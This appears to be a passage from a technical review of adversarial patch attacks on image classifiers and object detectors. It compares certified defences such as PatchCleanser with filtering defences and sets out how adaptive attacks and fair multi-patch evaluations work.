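The proof requires only that the classifier label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. The two masks may be in the same position, so this includes every mask applied alone.

If an attacker now adds a patch that mask A covers, the copy with mask A contains none of the attacker's pixels, so its label is correct. The copies in the first round therefore can't all receive the same wrong label.

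The second round can't accept a wrong label either. If a copy with another mask, B, has a wrong label, adding A removes the patch and gives the correct label. The results for B then disagree, so PatchCleanser discards that copy.

If the majority label is wrong, the second round includes the copy with mask A. Mask A already covers the patch, so the classifier gives the correct label whichever second mask is added, and PatchCleanser outputs that label.

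This argument holds regardless of what the patch looks like or what the attacker knows. Certifying a test image only requires checking the 36 single masks and 630 pairs of masks on the clean image, which takes 666 predictions and can be done without running an attack.

Xiang and colleagues also ran an attack on 1,000 ImageNet images to compare the two kinds of evidence. Accuracy was 77.2% with 100 attack steps and one position, and 69.9% with 200 steps and ten positions. Certified accuracy was 63.6%, so worst-case accuracy on these images lies between 63.6% and 69.9%. They optimised the patches against the undefended classifier, so an adaptive attack might lower accuracy further, but not below 63.6%.

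### What the guarantee costs

PatchCleanser with a vision transformer has a clean accuracy of 84.1% on ImageNet when set up for one 1% patch, compared with 84.8% for the undefended model. Its certified accuracy is 66.4% for a 1% patch, 62.1% for 2% and 59.0% for 3%. Smoothed-ViT, which votes over strips, reaches a certified accuracy of 43.8% for a 1% patch. PatchCleanser probably does better because two of its masks together hide at most an eighth of the image, while each 19-pixel strip in Smoothed-ViT leaves more than nine tenths blank.

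Transformers classify images well even when regions are hidden. Against a patch covering 2% of the image, certified accuracy was 62.1% with a transformer and 53.0% with a ResNet, after both had extra training on images with two large squares blanked out. Without that training, it fell to 59.4% with the transformer and 41.6% with the ResNet.

The main drawback of masking is that it is slow. An undefended transformer took 16.7 milliseconds per image, and PatchCleanser with 36 masks took 672. With only four masks it took 79 milliseconds, but each mask then had to be 128 pixels wide and hid a third of the image. Certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image fell from 62.2% to 44.3%, while clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

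PatchCURE reduces this computation by masking features inside the network instead of pixels. The early layers run once, and only the later layers run again for each mask. This works only if the early layers combine information over short distances, because otherwise the patch could affect every feature before the masks are applied. Masking at a later layer saves more time, but it restricts more of the network to local information, which tends to lower accuracy.

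The defender also has to limit the patch's size and shape in advance. Xiang and colleagues tested a version that covers every rectangle with up to 1% of the pixels, including long thin ones, using masks of six shapes. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for a square patch alone. Small objects are another weakness, since a mask can hide the whole object along with the patch.

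### Recovering the label or raising an alarm

PatchCleanser provides certified recovery, meaning the defence returns the correct label despite the attack. Certified detection is a weaker guarantee, under which the attack may trigger an alarm but cannot change the label unnoticed.

Detection needs only one round of masks. The defence raises an alarm unless every masked copy gets the same label. If all copies of the clean image get the correct label, so does the attacked copy whose mask covers the patch. If the attack changes the label of any other copy, the copies disagree and the defence raises an alarm. Otherwise, every copy keeps the correct label.

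*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) applies this to vision transformers by stopping the other tokens from attending to a square block of tokens, instead of blanking out pixels. A patch covering 2% of the image touches at most a 3×3 block of tokens, and a block of that size has 144 possible positions on the 14×14 grid. Without extra training, PatchCensor had a certified accuracy of 67.2% on ImageNet against such patches.

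Its clean accuracy was 81.8%, the same as the undefended model's, because the label comes from the unmasked image. But this figure doesn't count alarms. The predictions agreed for only 73.5% of clean images, so more than a quarter would raise an alarm with no attacker present. An attacker can also trigger alarms deliberately. Huang and colleagues argue that a warning is still useful in driver assistance because a person can take over, but Xiang and colleagues point out that a fully self-driving car has nobody to take over.

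Detection has a higher certified accuracy mainly when the defender accepts many alarms. In tests with the same masks and a 2% patch, Minority Reports, an older detection method, reached a certified accuracy of up to 74.3%. When Xiang and colleagues adjusted it to keep clean accuracy near 84%, its certified accuracy was about 60%, roughly the same as PatchCleanser's.

Agreement between masked copies also doesn't prove that the label of a new image is correct. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a clean image of a mud turtle produced 69 predictions of "mud turtle" and 53 of "terrapin". After the attack, all 122 were "terrapin", so the defence raised no alarm. The guarantee applies only if all the predictions on the clean image are correct, so this example doesn't violate it. But a user who receives only the attacked image can't check whether that condition was met.

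### How the cost grows with more patches

To cover K patches, Xiang and colleagues replace each single mask with a combination of K masks. With 36 mask positions and two patches, there are 630 pairs, or 666 if the two masks may share a position. PatchCleanser then runs as before, treating each combination as one mask.

Certified recovery requires the correct label under every two of these combinations. There are about 222,000 ways to choose two, but many hide the same squares. The number of different masked images is the number of ways to choose between one and 2K positions out of 36:

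C(36, 1) + C(36, 2) + … + C(36, 2K)

For two patches this gives 66,711. The table shows how the computation grows, assuming 56-pixel masks and 16.7 milliseconds per prediction, the time an undefended transformer takes. These figures are calculated from the method, not measured.

| Patches | Predictions in the first round | Predictions to certify | Time to certify one image | Most of the image hidden at once |
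|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 666 | 11 seconds | 12.5% |
| 2 | 666 | 66,711 | 19 minutes | 25% |
| 3 | 7,806 | 2,391,495 | 11 hours | 37.5% |
| 4 | 66,711 | 40,999,515 | 8 days | 50% |

Faster hardware and processing many copies at once would shorten these times. Certification can stop at the first wrong prediction and is needed only for testing. But every image the system classifies needs at least the first round, which takes 11 seconds for two patches and 19 minutes for four.

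An attack can also force the defence to run the second round. Xiang and colleagues describe a version of this round that needs fewer predictions because it compares masks with different labels two at a time. The classifier labels the image with both masks applied, and the defence drops the mask whose label doesn't match the result. A mask that covers every patch is never dropped, because adding another mask still gives the correct label. Each first-round mask adds at most one comparison, so two patches would take at most about 1,330 predictions in total. Certified accuracy is the same as with the original second round, but clean accuracy is slightly lower.

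Using fewer positions also saves time. With nine positions, certifying against two patches takes only 255 predictions. But the masks would have to be 90 pixels wide, and four of them could hide 65% of the image.

### PatchCleanser's results for two patches

Xiang and colleagues certified PatchCleanser against two 1% patches on 500 images from each dataset. They don't say how many mask positions they used in this test.

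| Dataset | Two 1% patches | One 2% patch |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 45.8% | 63.2% |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet labels) | 89.2% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.6% | 91.2% |

Splitting the same area into two patches lowered certified accuracy on ImageNet by 17 points, far more than the sampling error of about two points. In a separate test, PatchCleanser certified 46.1% of images against a single 64×64 patch, which covers 8% of the image. Splitting a 2% patch in two therefore lowered certified accuracy about as much as quadrupling its area. This may be because the masks hide similar amounts of the image in both cases. Two masks for a 64-pixel patch can hide 32% of the image, and four masks for 23-pixel patches can hide 25%.

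Even so, PatchCleanser certifies slightly more images against two 1% patches than Smoothed-ViT does against one. It certifies 45.8%, which is lower than Filtered-ViT's 51.9% accuracy for two patches, but Filtered-ViT was tested against a single attack with patches in the corners. PatchCleanser's figure holds for any two 1% square patches, wherever they are.

### Covering two patches with one window

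In *ViP*, Li, Zhang and Xie detect two patches with only 196 masks. They treat the image as if its left edge joined its right edge and its top joined its bottom. The 14 columns of tiles then form a ring, on which two patches are never more than 7 columns apart. If each patch touches at most p columns, a window p + 7 columns wide can therefore cover both. The same holds for rows, and a window can start at any of the 196 tiles, which gives 196 masks.

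The window has to be large because it also hides everything between the patches. This table gives the certified detection accuracy on ImageNet for two patches.

| Tiles each patch can touch | Patch width, at most | Window | Image hidden | Certified detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 17 pixels | 9×9 tiles | 41% | 42.0% |
| 3×3 | 33 pixels | 10×10 tiles | 51% | 33.3% |
| 4×4 | 49 pixels | 11×11 tiles | 62% | 23.9% |
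| 5×5 | 65 pixels | 12×12 tiles | 73% | 14.1% |
| 6×6 | 81 pixels | 13×13 tiles | 86% | 4.8% |

A 1% patch is 23 pixels wide and can touch 3×3 tiles, so the figure for two 1% patches is 33.3%. That is lower than PatchCleanser's 45.8%, although detection is the easier task.

These results used a transformer pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of images. Replacing it with an ordinary vision transformer lowered the figure in the first row from 42.0% to 22.2%. Training a model to cope with missing regions may therefore help at least as much as arranging the masks better.

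Li and colleagues consider at most two patches, but their argument extends to more. On a ring of 14 columns, three patches always leave a gap of at least 5 between two neighbouring starting columns, and four leave a gap of at least 4. With 1% patches, the window then has to be 12×12 tiles for three patches and 13×13 for four. The last two rows of the table use these windows, so certified detection would be 14.1% for three patches and 4.8% for four.

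### A check for recovery also works for detection

PatchCleanser's existing results imply better detection figures, although neither group points this out. Its certificate for one patch requires the model to give the correct label under every pair of masks. Some pair of masks covers any two patches of the same size, so if an image passes that check, the copy masked with that pair still gets the correct label after an attack. A defence that raises an alarm unless all 666 masked copies agree would therefore detect any successful two-patch attack on such an image.

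Certified detection of two 1% patches would then be 66.4%, which is twice ViP's figure but would require about three times as many predictions. In the same way, the certificate for recovery from two patches also certifies detection of four. PatchCleanser's 45.8% for two-patch recovery is therefore also a certified detection rate for four 1% patches anywhere in the image, though checking each image would take 66,711 predictions with 36 mask positions.

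PatchCensor could use pairs of masks in the same way, but its 144 positions would give 10,440 combinations for two patches. Huang and colleagues leave defending against several patches to future work because the number of masks might be too large. They suggest finer masks or a vote that guarantees the result only with high probability.

### Is one round enough for recovery?

*CertMask* claims to recover the correct label despite a single patch, using one round of masks. It arranges the masks so that each possible patch position is covered by a fixed number of them, six in the main tests. It reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

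CertMask's rule for choosing the label makes this claim doubtful. If the copies disagree and one label appears exactly six times, CertMask outputs that label. Otherwise it outputs the majority label. An attacker who controls every copy in which the patch is still visible could leave one of them correct and give all the others the same wrong label. The correct label would then appear seven times, no label would appear exactly six times, and CertMask would output the wrong label, which has the majority.

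A recovery guarantee would have to rule this out. The 75.5% is close to the detection results for the same patch size from Minority Reports (74.3%) and ViP (74.6%), which also rely on one round of masks. It is probably better to treat the figure as certified detection until a proof covers the voting rule.

The advantage in speed is also unclear. *CertMask* describes its computation as growing with the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's worst case grows with the square of that number. But by the paper's formula, covering each possible position of a 2% patch with six masks requires 1,176 masks in total. PatchCleanser usually needs 36 predictions for a clean image and 666 for the full certificate.

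### Attacks outside the guarantee

DorPatch, an attack presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024, violates the assumption that one mask can cover the whole patch. It spreads the attacker's pixels over several regions and optimises them so that the attack still works when part of the image is hidden. DorPatch evaded PatchCleanser and several defences that offer no guarantees, in digital and printed tests. For some images, PatchCleanser produced the same wrong label under every pair of masks, so the label passed its check.

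Multiple patches can defeat PatchCleanser without contradicting its theorem, because the usual certificate covers only one square patch of limited size. The proof starts from a mask that removes all of the attacker's pixels. If the patches are too far apart for any single mask to cover, every first-round copy still contains some of those pixels. The classifier can then give all 36 copies the same wrong label.

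A certificate for K patches would cover DorPatch only if K masks could hide all of its regions. A defender can increase K, but the number of predictions soon becomes impractical, and the masks hide more of the object. If the attacker's regions exceed the chosen limit, the guarantee no longer applies, and the user can't tell this from the output.

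## Do filters hold against an attacker who knows them?

A filter that stops ordinary patches can fail badly when the attacker optimises the patches through the filter. In 2020, such an adaptive attack cut accuracy with two early filters from 45–78% to 3–14%. Results for newer defences vary more, but most of their adaptive tests involve convolutional networks and person detectors. Nobody appears to have run an adaptive test on Filtered-ViT. Its median filter looks easier to attack than the two early filters, because gradients pass through it and smooth patches come out almost unchanged.

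### How two early filters failed

Local gradient smoothing (LGS) assumes that pixel values change more sharply inside an adversarial patch than elsewhere. It measures the sharpness of the change at every pixel and scales the results so that the smoothest place in the image gets 0 and the sharpest gets 1. Call this value g. The filter keeps g only in 15×15-pixel blocks where its average is above 0.1, and sets it to zero everywhere else. It then darkens each pixel:

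x̂ = x · (1 − λg)

At λ = 2.3, any pixel with g above 0.43 in a flagged block turns black. In *Local Gradients Smoothing*, a 42×42-pixel LaVAN patch reduced Inception v3's accuracy to 11.0%, and the filter raised it to 70.9%.

Digital watermarking, which Jamie Hayes proposed in 2018, computes how strongly each pixel affects the classification loss, finds regions where many pixels have a large effect, and masks them. In a clean image, the most influential region is often the object, so the filter masks that instead. When *Local Gradients Smoothing* compared the two filters, digital watermarking therefore scored higher with a patch in the image (67.7%) than without one (52.8%).

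In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) attacked both filters on the classifiers the filters' inventors had used. They first ran an ordinary gradient attack that ignored the filter and got scores close to the published ones. Then they included the filter in the attack. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

| Filter | Attack | 42×42 patch | 52×52 patch | 60×60 patch |
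|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | Ignores the filter | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| LGS | Includes the filter | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | Ignores the filter | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital watermarking | Includes the filter | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The attacker could use only the corners of the image, so stronger attacks were possible. Even so, accuracy with LGS was close to that of an undefended model. Without a defence, Inception v3 had kept 11.0%, 2.8% and 0.8% accuracy against LaVAN patches of the same three sizes, although the two experiments used different attacks. Li and colleagues later wrote that accuracy drops to about 50% when the attacker knows the filter, but no score in the table supports that figure.

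*Local Gradients Smoothing* claimed that its filter, LGS, was by far the most resistant to an attack that approximates gradients. Chiang and colleagues attacked LGS successfully without an approximation, because its multiplication by 1 − λg has a useful gradient even though its block threshold does not.

### Attacking a filter that has no gradient

With a filter F in front of the classifier, the chain rule gives the gradient that a white-box attacker needs as

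Jᵀ · h

where h is the gradient of the loss with respect to the filtered image, and the matrix J records how each filtered pixel responds to each original pixel. Some filters make J useless. If a filter rounds pixel values to the nearest ten, for example, changing a value from 141 to 142 leaves the output at 140. The matrix J is then zero, and the attacker learns nothing.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets around this. The attacker runs the real filter to get the label but uses a simpler stand-in to compute the gradient. The usual stand-in is the identity, which treats each filtered pixel as if it changed exactly as much as the original. For the rounding filter, this approximation is wrong for a change of one but about right for a change of thirty. Chiang and colleagues used BPDA to break digital watermarking.

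A random filter raises a different problem, because a patch that works on one run may fail on the next. The attacker can average the gradient over N runs with different random choices r:

(1/N) Σᵣ ∇L(Fᵣ(x'))

The attack then tends to produce patches that work for most of the choices. This is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Brown and colleagues used the same idea to make printed patches work at many angles. Against STRAP-ViT, which picks one of 15 sequences of operations for each token, the attacker would average over those sequences.

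*DRIFT* (2025) proposes a defence against faint perturbations of the whole image. Its tests combine both tools and include two vision transformers. It cites earlier findings that many defences which transform the input collapse under such attacks. But a failed attack doesn't prove that a defence works, because the attack is weak if it uses a poor stand-in or too few runs.

### Patches that don't look like patches

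Some defences fail even when the attacker has not optimised against them. The attack in *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) makes patches that people can hardly see. It chooses a place where the classifier is sensitive and existing texture hides changes, then alters the brightness of the pixels there while keeping their base colour. In a study, 28 participants picked out the attacked image in 4.2% of cases, compared with 94.5% for an older attack that also limits how much each pixel changes.

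The next table shows how often a patch still produced the target label, "toaster", after each of six defences processed the image. A lower rate means a better defence.

| Defence | How it works | Brown and colleagues' patch | LaVAN | IAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | Looks for high entropy | 46.8% | 50.9% | 78.6% |
| Jujutsu | Looks for influential pixels, then repairs the region | 0.0% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
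| SAC | Trained network outlines the patch | 2.7% | 3.8% | 100% |
| Digital watermarking | Looks for influential pixels | 1.4% | 54.0% | 89.8% |
| DIFFender | Image generator locates and restores the region | 35.5% | 53.2% | 99.8% |
| DiffPAD | Image generator locates and restores the region | 33.2% | 39.8% | 98.6% |

Dutta and Zhang made all of these patches beforehand on an undefended ResNet-50. The defences failed because they detect conspicuous features that the patches lacked, and a patch optimised against a particular defence might succeed even more often. The percentages also exclude cases in which the classifier gave some other wrong label.

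Each patch covered 14% of the image, and Dutta and Zhang say the attack weakens as patches shrink, so the results don't carry over to 1% patches. IAP also fooled two Swin transformers more than 99% of the time, but neither model had a defence.

A median filter might do better here than some of the six. Dutta and Zhang list as a limitation that their method updates each pixel independently of its neighbours, which can make single pixels unnaturally bright or dark. A median filter is good at removing such pixels. An attacker who knew about the filter could avoid this by making the patch smoother. Nobody appears to have tested a median filter against either kind of patch.

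### What a benchmark of eleven defences found

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 defences on 94,000 images, using 13 attacks and 11 object detectors. Most of the attacks try to hide people. The main score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds more people with fewer false alarms.

Defences that located patches more accurately did not reliably protect better. NAPGuard drew the most accurate outlines, but NutNet, whose outlines were only average, let the fewest attacks succeed. Accuracy is usually scored as in Jedi's tests, by dividing the overlap between the mask and the patch by their combined area. A mask that hides all of a 2,000-pixel patch and 8,000 pixels of background scores only 0.2, although it removes the patch. A mask can also score well and still miss part of the attack.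 The score also doesn't depend on what the extra masked pixels show. PAD, one of the best defences on digital images, did worse on photographs of printed patches because it sometimes mistook people for patches.

Patches that resemble ordinary pictures were the hardest to locate. Zheng and colleagues argue that this is because the defences were trained on too narrow a range of patches. Earlier researchers had attributed the difficulty to fine detail, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between natural-looking and other patches. Retraining three defences on more varied examples raised average precision considerably, even for two attacks missing from the training set. Natural-looking patches also did less damage. Without a defence, average precision was 73.5 under one such attack and 33.9 under an ordinary one.

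In the adaptive tests, LGS was among the easier defences to bypass, because the attacker only had to optimise for smooth patches. Jedi held up better. A patch with low entropy can escape it, but lowering the entropy also weakened the attack. PAD and DIFFender were also relatively robust. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to PAD's large segmentation network and DIFFender's randomness, which both make useful gradients hard to obtain.

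That is a weaker reason for confidence than Jedi's, because a defence whose gradients are hard to use may resist only gradient-based attacks. IAP used no gradients from DIFFender and still succeeded in 99.8% of cases, though it attacked a classifier and used large patches made for individual images.

The benchmark also includes a test with one, two and three patches. The table shows average precision for YOLOv3, a convolutional detector.

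| Defence | One patch | Two patches | Three patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 29.8 | 27.1 |
| Jedi | 68.4 | 64.2 | 62.4 |
| LGS | 78.4 | 74.8 | 72.6 |
| PAD | 86.6 | 80.2 | 81.3 |
| NutNet | 87.4 | 84.0 | 82.1 |

Going from one patch to three lowered the undefended detector's score by 5.1 points and the four defences' scores by between 5.3 and 6.0. More patches therefore did slightly more harm, but they didn't overwhelm the defences. These patches came from a standard attack that ignores the defences, so the result is weak evidence of how the defences would perform against three patches optimised together to get past one of them. The benchmark has no three-patch results for its two certified defences. ObjectSeeker, one of the two, needs computation that grows exponentially with the number of patches.

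Only one of the 11 detectors, DDETR, uses a transformer, and it was the most vulnerable. Its average precision without a defence was 4.6, compared with 30.7 across all detectors. All nine defences tested on the full set of detectors also did worse on DDETR than on average. LGS scored 58.5 on DDETR compared with 71.6 overall, and Jedi scored 37.8 compared with 58.9. This suggests that results from convolutional detectors may overstate how well a defence protects transformers, but the evidence comes from a single model.

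### An adaptive test from 2026

In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran adaptive attacks on their own defence, ASD, and on several older ones. ASD measures detail in the image at several scales, from fine texture to broad shapes, and blurs every region where the detail is unusually strong. Like LGS, it filters high-contrast regions.

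The table gives average precision for two versions of Faster R-CNN, a convolutional detector, when people carry a patch. One version had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training, which uses images with faint perturbations.

| Defence | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 55.5 |
| LGS | 24.8 | 63.3 |
| NAPGuard | 47.0 | 82.1 |
| SAC | 57.7 | 55.5 |
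| ASD | 58.8 | 88.0 |
| Jedi | 64.4 | 72.0 |

With ordinary training, the detector did worse with LGS than with no filter. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this. The filter may have darkened detail on the person as well as the patch, or the attack on the undefended detector may have been weaker than it could have been.

The 58.8 for ASD is the lowest of three results, and it came from an attack that limited the patch's contrast so that the filter would not react to it. An attack straight through the filter left 71.7, and one that also penalised strong detail left 71.9. If Zhang and colleagues had tried only the attack straight through the filter, ASD would have looked about 13 points better. An attack that ignored ASD left 83.8.

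With adversarial training, the low-contrast patch became the weakest of the three attacks and left accuracy at 92.7. The filter handles strong patterns and the training handles faint ones, so fewer patterns are left for the attacker to use. It may therefore be better to judge the filter and classifier together, since the filter's value depends on how well the classifier copes with whatever gets through.

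This study's closest test to an attack with many patches is clothing covered in a repeated pattern. ASD raised average precision against this clothing from 0.2 to only 15.9 with ordinary training. Average precision reached 70.1 when ASD was combined with adversarial training.

Zhang and colleagues also tested RF-DETR, a detector built on a vision transformer. ASD raised its average precision from 72.7 to 89.2. The patch had done little damage without ASD, so this was a much easier test than the one on Faster R-CNN.

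### Is a median filter any harder to attack?

A median filter can raise accuracy under attack without removing the patch. In *Local Gradients Smoothing*, a plain median filter with a 3-pixel window raised accuracy under a 42×42-pixel LaVAN patch from 11.0% to 63.9%. The window is far too small to reach clean pixels from the middle of the patch, so the filter must have disturbed a fine pattern that the attack relied on. The attacker had made the patch without the filter in place. Filtered-ViT's reported gains could have the same cause.

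An attacker who includes SMART-VMF in the optimisation could compute gradients through it with little trouble. Each Weiszfeld step is a weighted average of the colours in the window, which is differentiable except when a distance is zero, and Khanal and colleagues rule that out by setting a minimum distance. The colour and position weights and the softmax over the three windows are also differentiable, so the chain rule gives the gradient through the whole filter.

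The classical vector median filter is slightly harder to attack with gradients, because it copies one pixel from the window and can suddenly switch to another. Its output still changes with the copied pixel, so the gradient isn't zero. An attacker could also approximate the filter with an average of the window, as *DRIFT* mentions.

Only the vote over strips has no useful gradient, and the attacker can replace it with average softmax scores, as Levine and Feizi did.

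A smooth patch is the natural test because the filter barely changes it. This follows from the equations, provided that the attention scores don't vary within the window:

- If every colour in a window shifts by the same amount, the differences between them stay the same. So do the weights and distances, and the output shifts by exactly that amount.
- If the colour changes at a steady rate across the window, each pixel has a counterpart on the opposite side of the centre that differs from it by the same amount in the other direction. Their pulls cancel, and the filter returns the centre pixel unchanged.

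Wherever the window lies entirely inside the patch, flat areas and gentle colour gradients therefore pass through the filter intact.

Smoothness restricts the attacker, since a smooth patch has fewer independent colours to optimise. The results on detectors suggest that attackers can often succeed despite this restriction. Smooth patches got past LGS, and the objective Zheng and colleagues give for their benchmark patches already rewards smoothness. It is an open question whether smooth 1% patches can fool a vision transformer that votes over strips.

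If a smooth patch gets through the filter, only strip voting remains as a defence. The published Smoothed-ViT results allow a rough estimate of the lowest accuracy an adaptive attack could cause. With 19-pixel strips and the larger vote leads needed after filtering, the same straight-line trend as before gives certified accuracies of about 40% for one 1% patch and 27% for four in the corners. Filtered-ViT may have a better classifier, which would raise both figures.

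### What a fair test with several patches would need

The attack should optimise all the patches together against the complete system, including the filter, the strips and a usable substitute for the vote. Patches optimised separately can't compensate for one another, and those optimised without the filter mainly test whether it happens to disrupt them. SpaNN was tested against an adaptive attack, but with only one patch per object.

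One attack isn't enough to test a filter, as the three results for ASD show. Each attack should also search from many different starting patches, because a single search can get stuck. *MRCert*'s own attack runs 150 steps from each of 80 random starts per image and keeps the worst result.

A black-box attack is a useful check on a white-box attack's gradients, because if it does more damage, the white-box attack has failed to find good ones. *STROKE* (2026) reports tests of a black-box attack called Patch-RS. At the speed Salman and colleagues measured for strip voting with ViT-B, 10,000 queries would take about five minutes per image, not counting the filter.

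Patch positions should vary too, because they determine how many strips the patches touch. Patches confined to the corners were enough to break LGS, but a defence that survives such a test may still fail when patches are placed elsewhere. DorPatch showed how much damage an attacker can do to masking defences by spreading out the altered regions.

To isolate the effect of the number of patches, the total patched area has to stay the same. On a 224×224-pixel image, these sizes would work:

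| Patches | Side of each | Total patched area | Window needed for a clean majority at a patch's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 pixels | 4.2% | 67×67 |
| 2 | 33 pixels | 4.3% | 47×47 |
| 3 | 27 pixels | 4.4% | 39×39 |
| 4 | 23 pixels | 4.2% | 33×33 |
| 132 | 4 pixels | 4.2% | 7×7 |

The last row is a check that the filter works. If the 132 tiny patches are well separated, a plain 7×7 median should remove them all. If SMART-VMF can't, its weights are preserving the patches. If it removes them but makes no difference in the other rows, it works as designed but its windows are too small for the attack.

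Accuracy should never rise when the attacker gets more steps, more starting points or a wider choice of positions, because the attacker could choose not to use them. If accuracy does rise, the attacker's search was too weak.

The same test needs an undefended transformer, to show that the attack is strong. *STROKE* reports that Patch-RS has a success rate of 82.1% against ViT-B/16 when it may alter 1% of the image, and 94.3% at 2%. If a white-box attack with four 1% patches did much worse than that on an undefended transformer, the attack would probably be at fault. The test should also include the transformer with strip voting but no filter. Each system should be tested with patches optimised against it, because reusing one system's patches on another gives the second an unfair advantage.

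Each model needs only one score on unattacked images, since adding patches to other images can't change it. *PASA-KV* (2026), a study of patches that disrupt robot-control models, reports clean scores this way and labels its patches as fixed and non-adaptive. The clean score matters because a defence that greatly reduces success in clean trials can still look excellent if judged only by the gap between clean and attacked trials. With one version of the study's defence, robots succeeded in 49.7% of attacked trials and 53% of clean ones, compared with 93.5% of clean trials without the defence.

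Empirical and certified accuracy belong in separate columns because empirical accuracy is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower bound. Chiang and colleagues warn that the empirical bound can be very loose. *MRCert* also runs its attack and its certification as separate experiments. Its attack leaves out the step that recovers the label, so it isn't fully adaptive, but this affects only the empirical figure. With 19-pixel strips, Filtered-ViT would have a certified accuracy of 0% against four 1% patches anywhere in the image, whatever its empirical accuracy.
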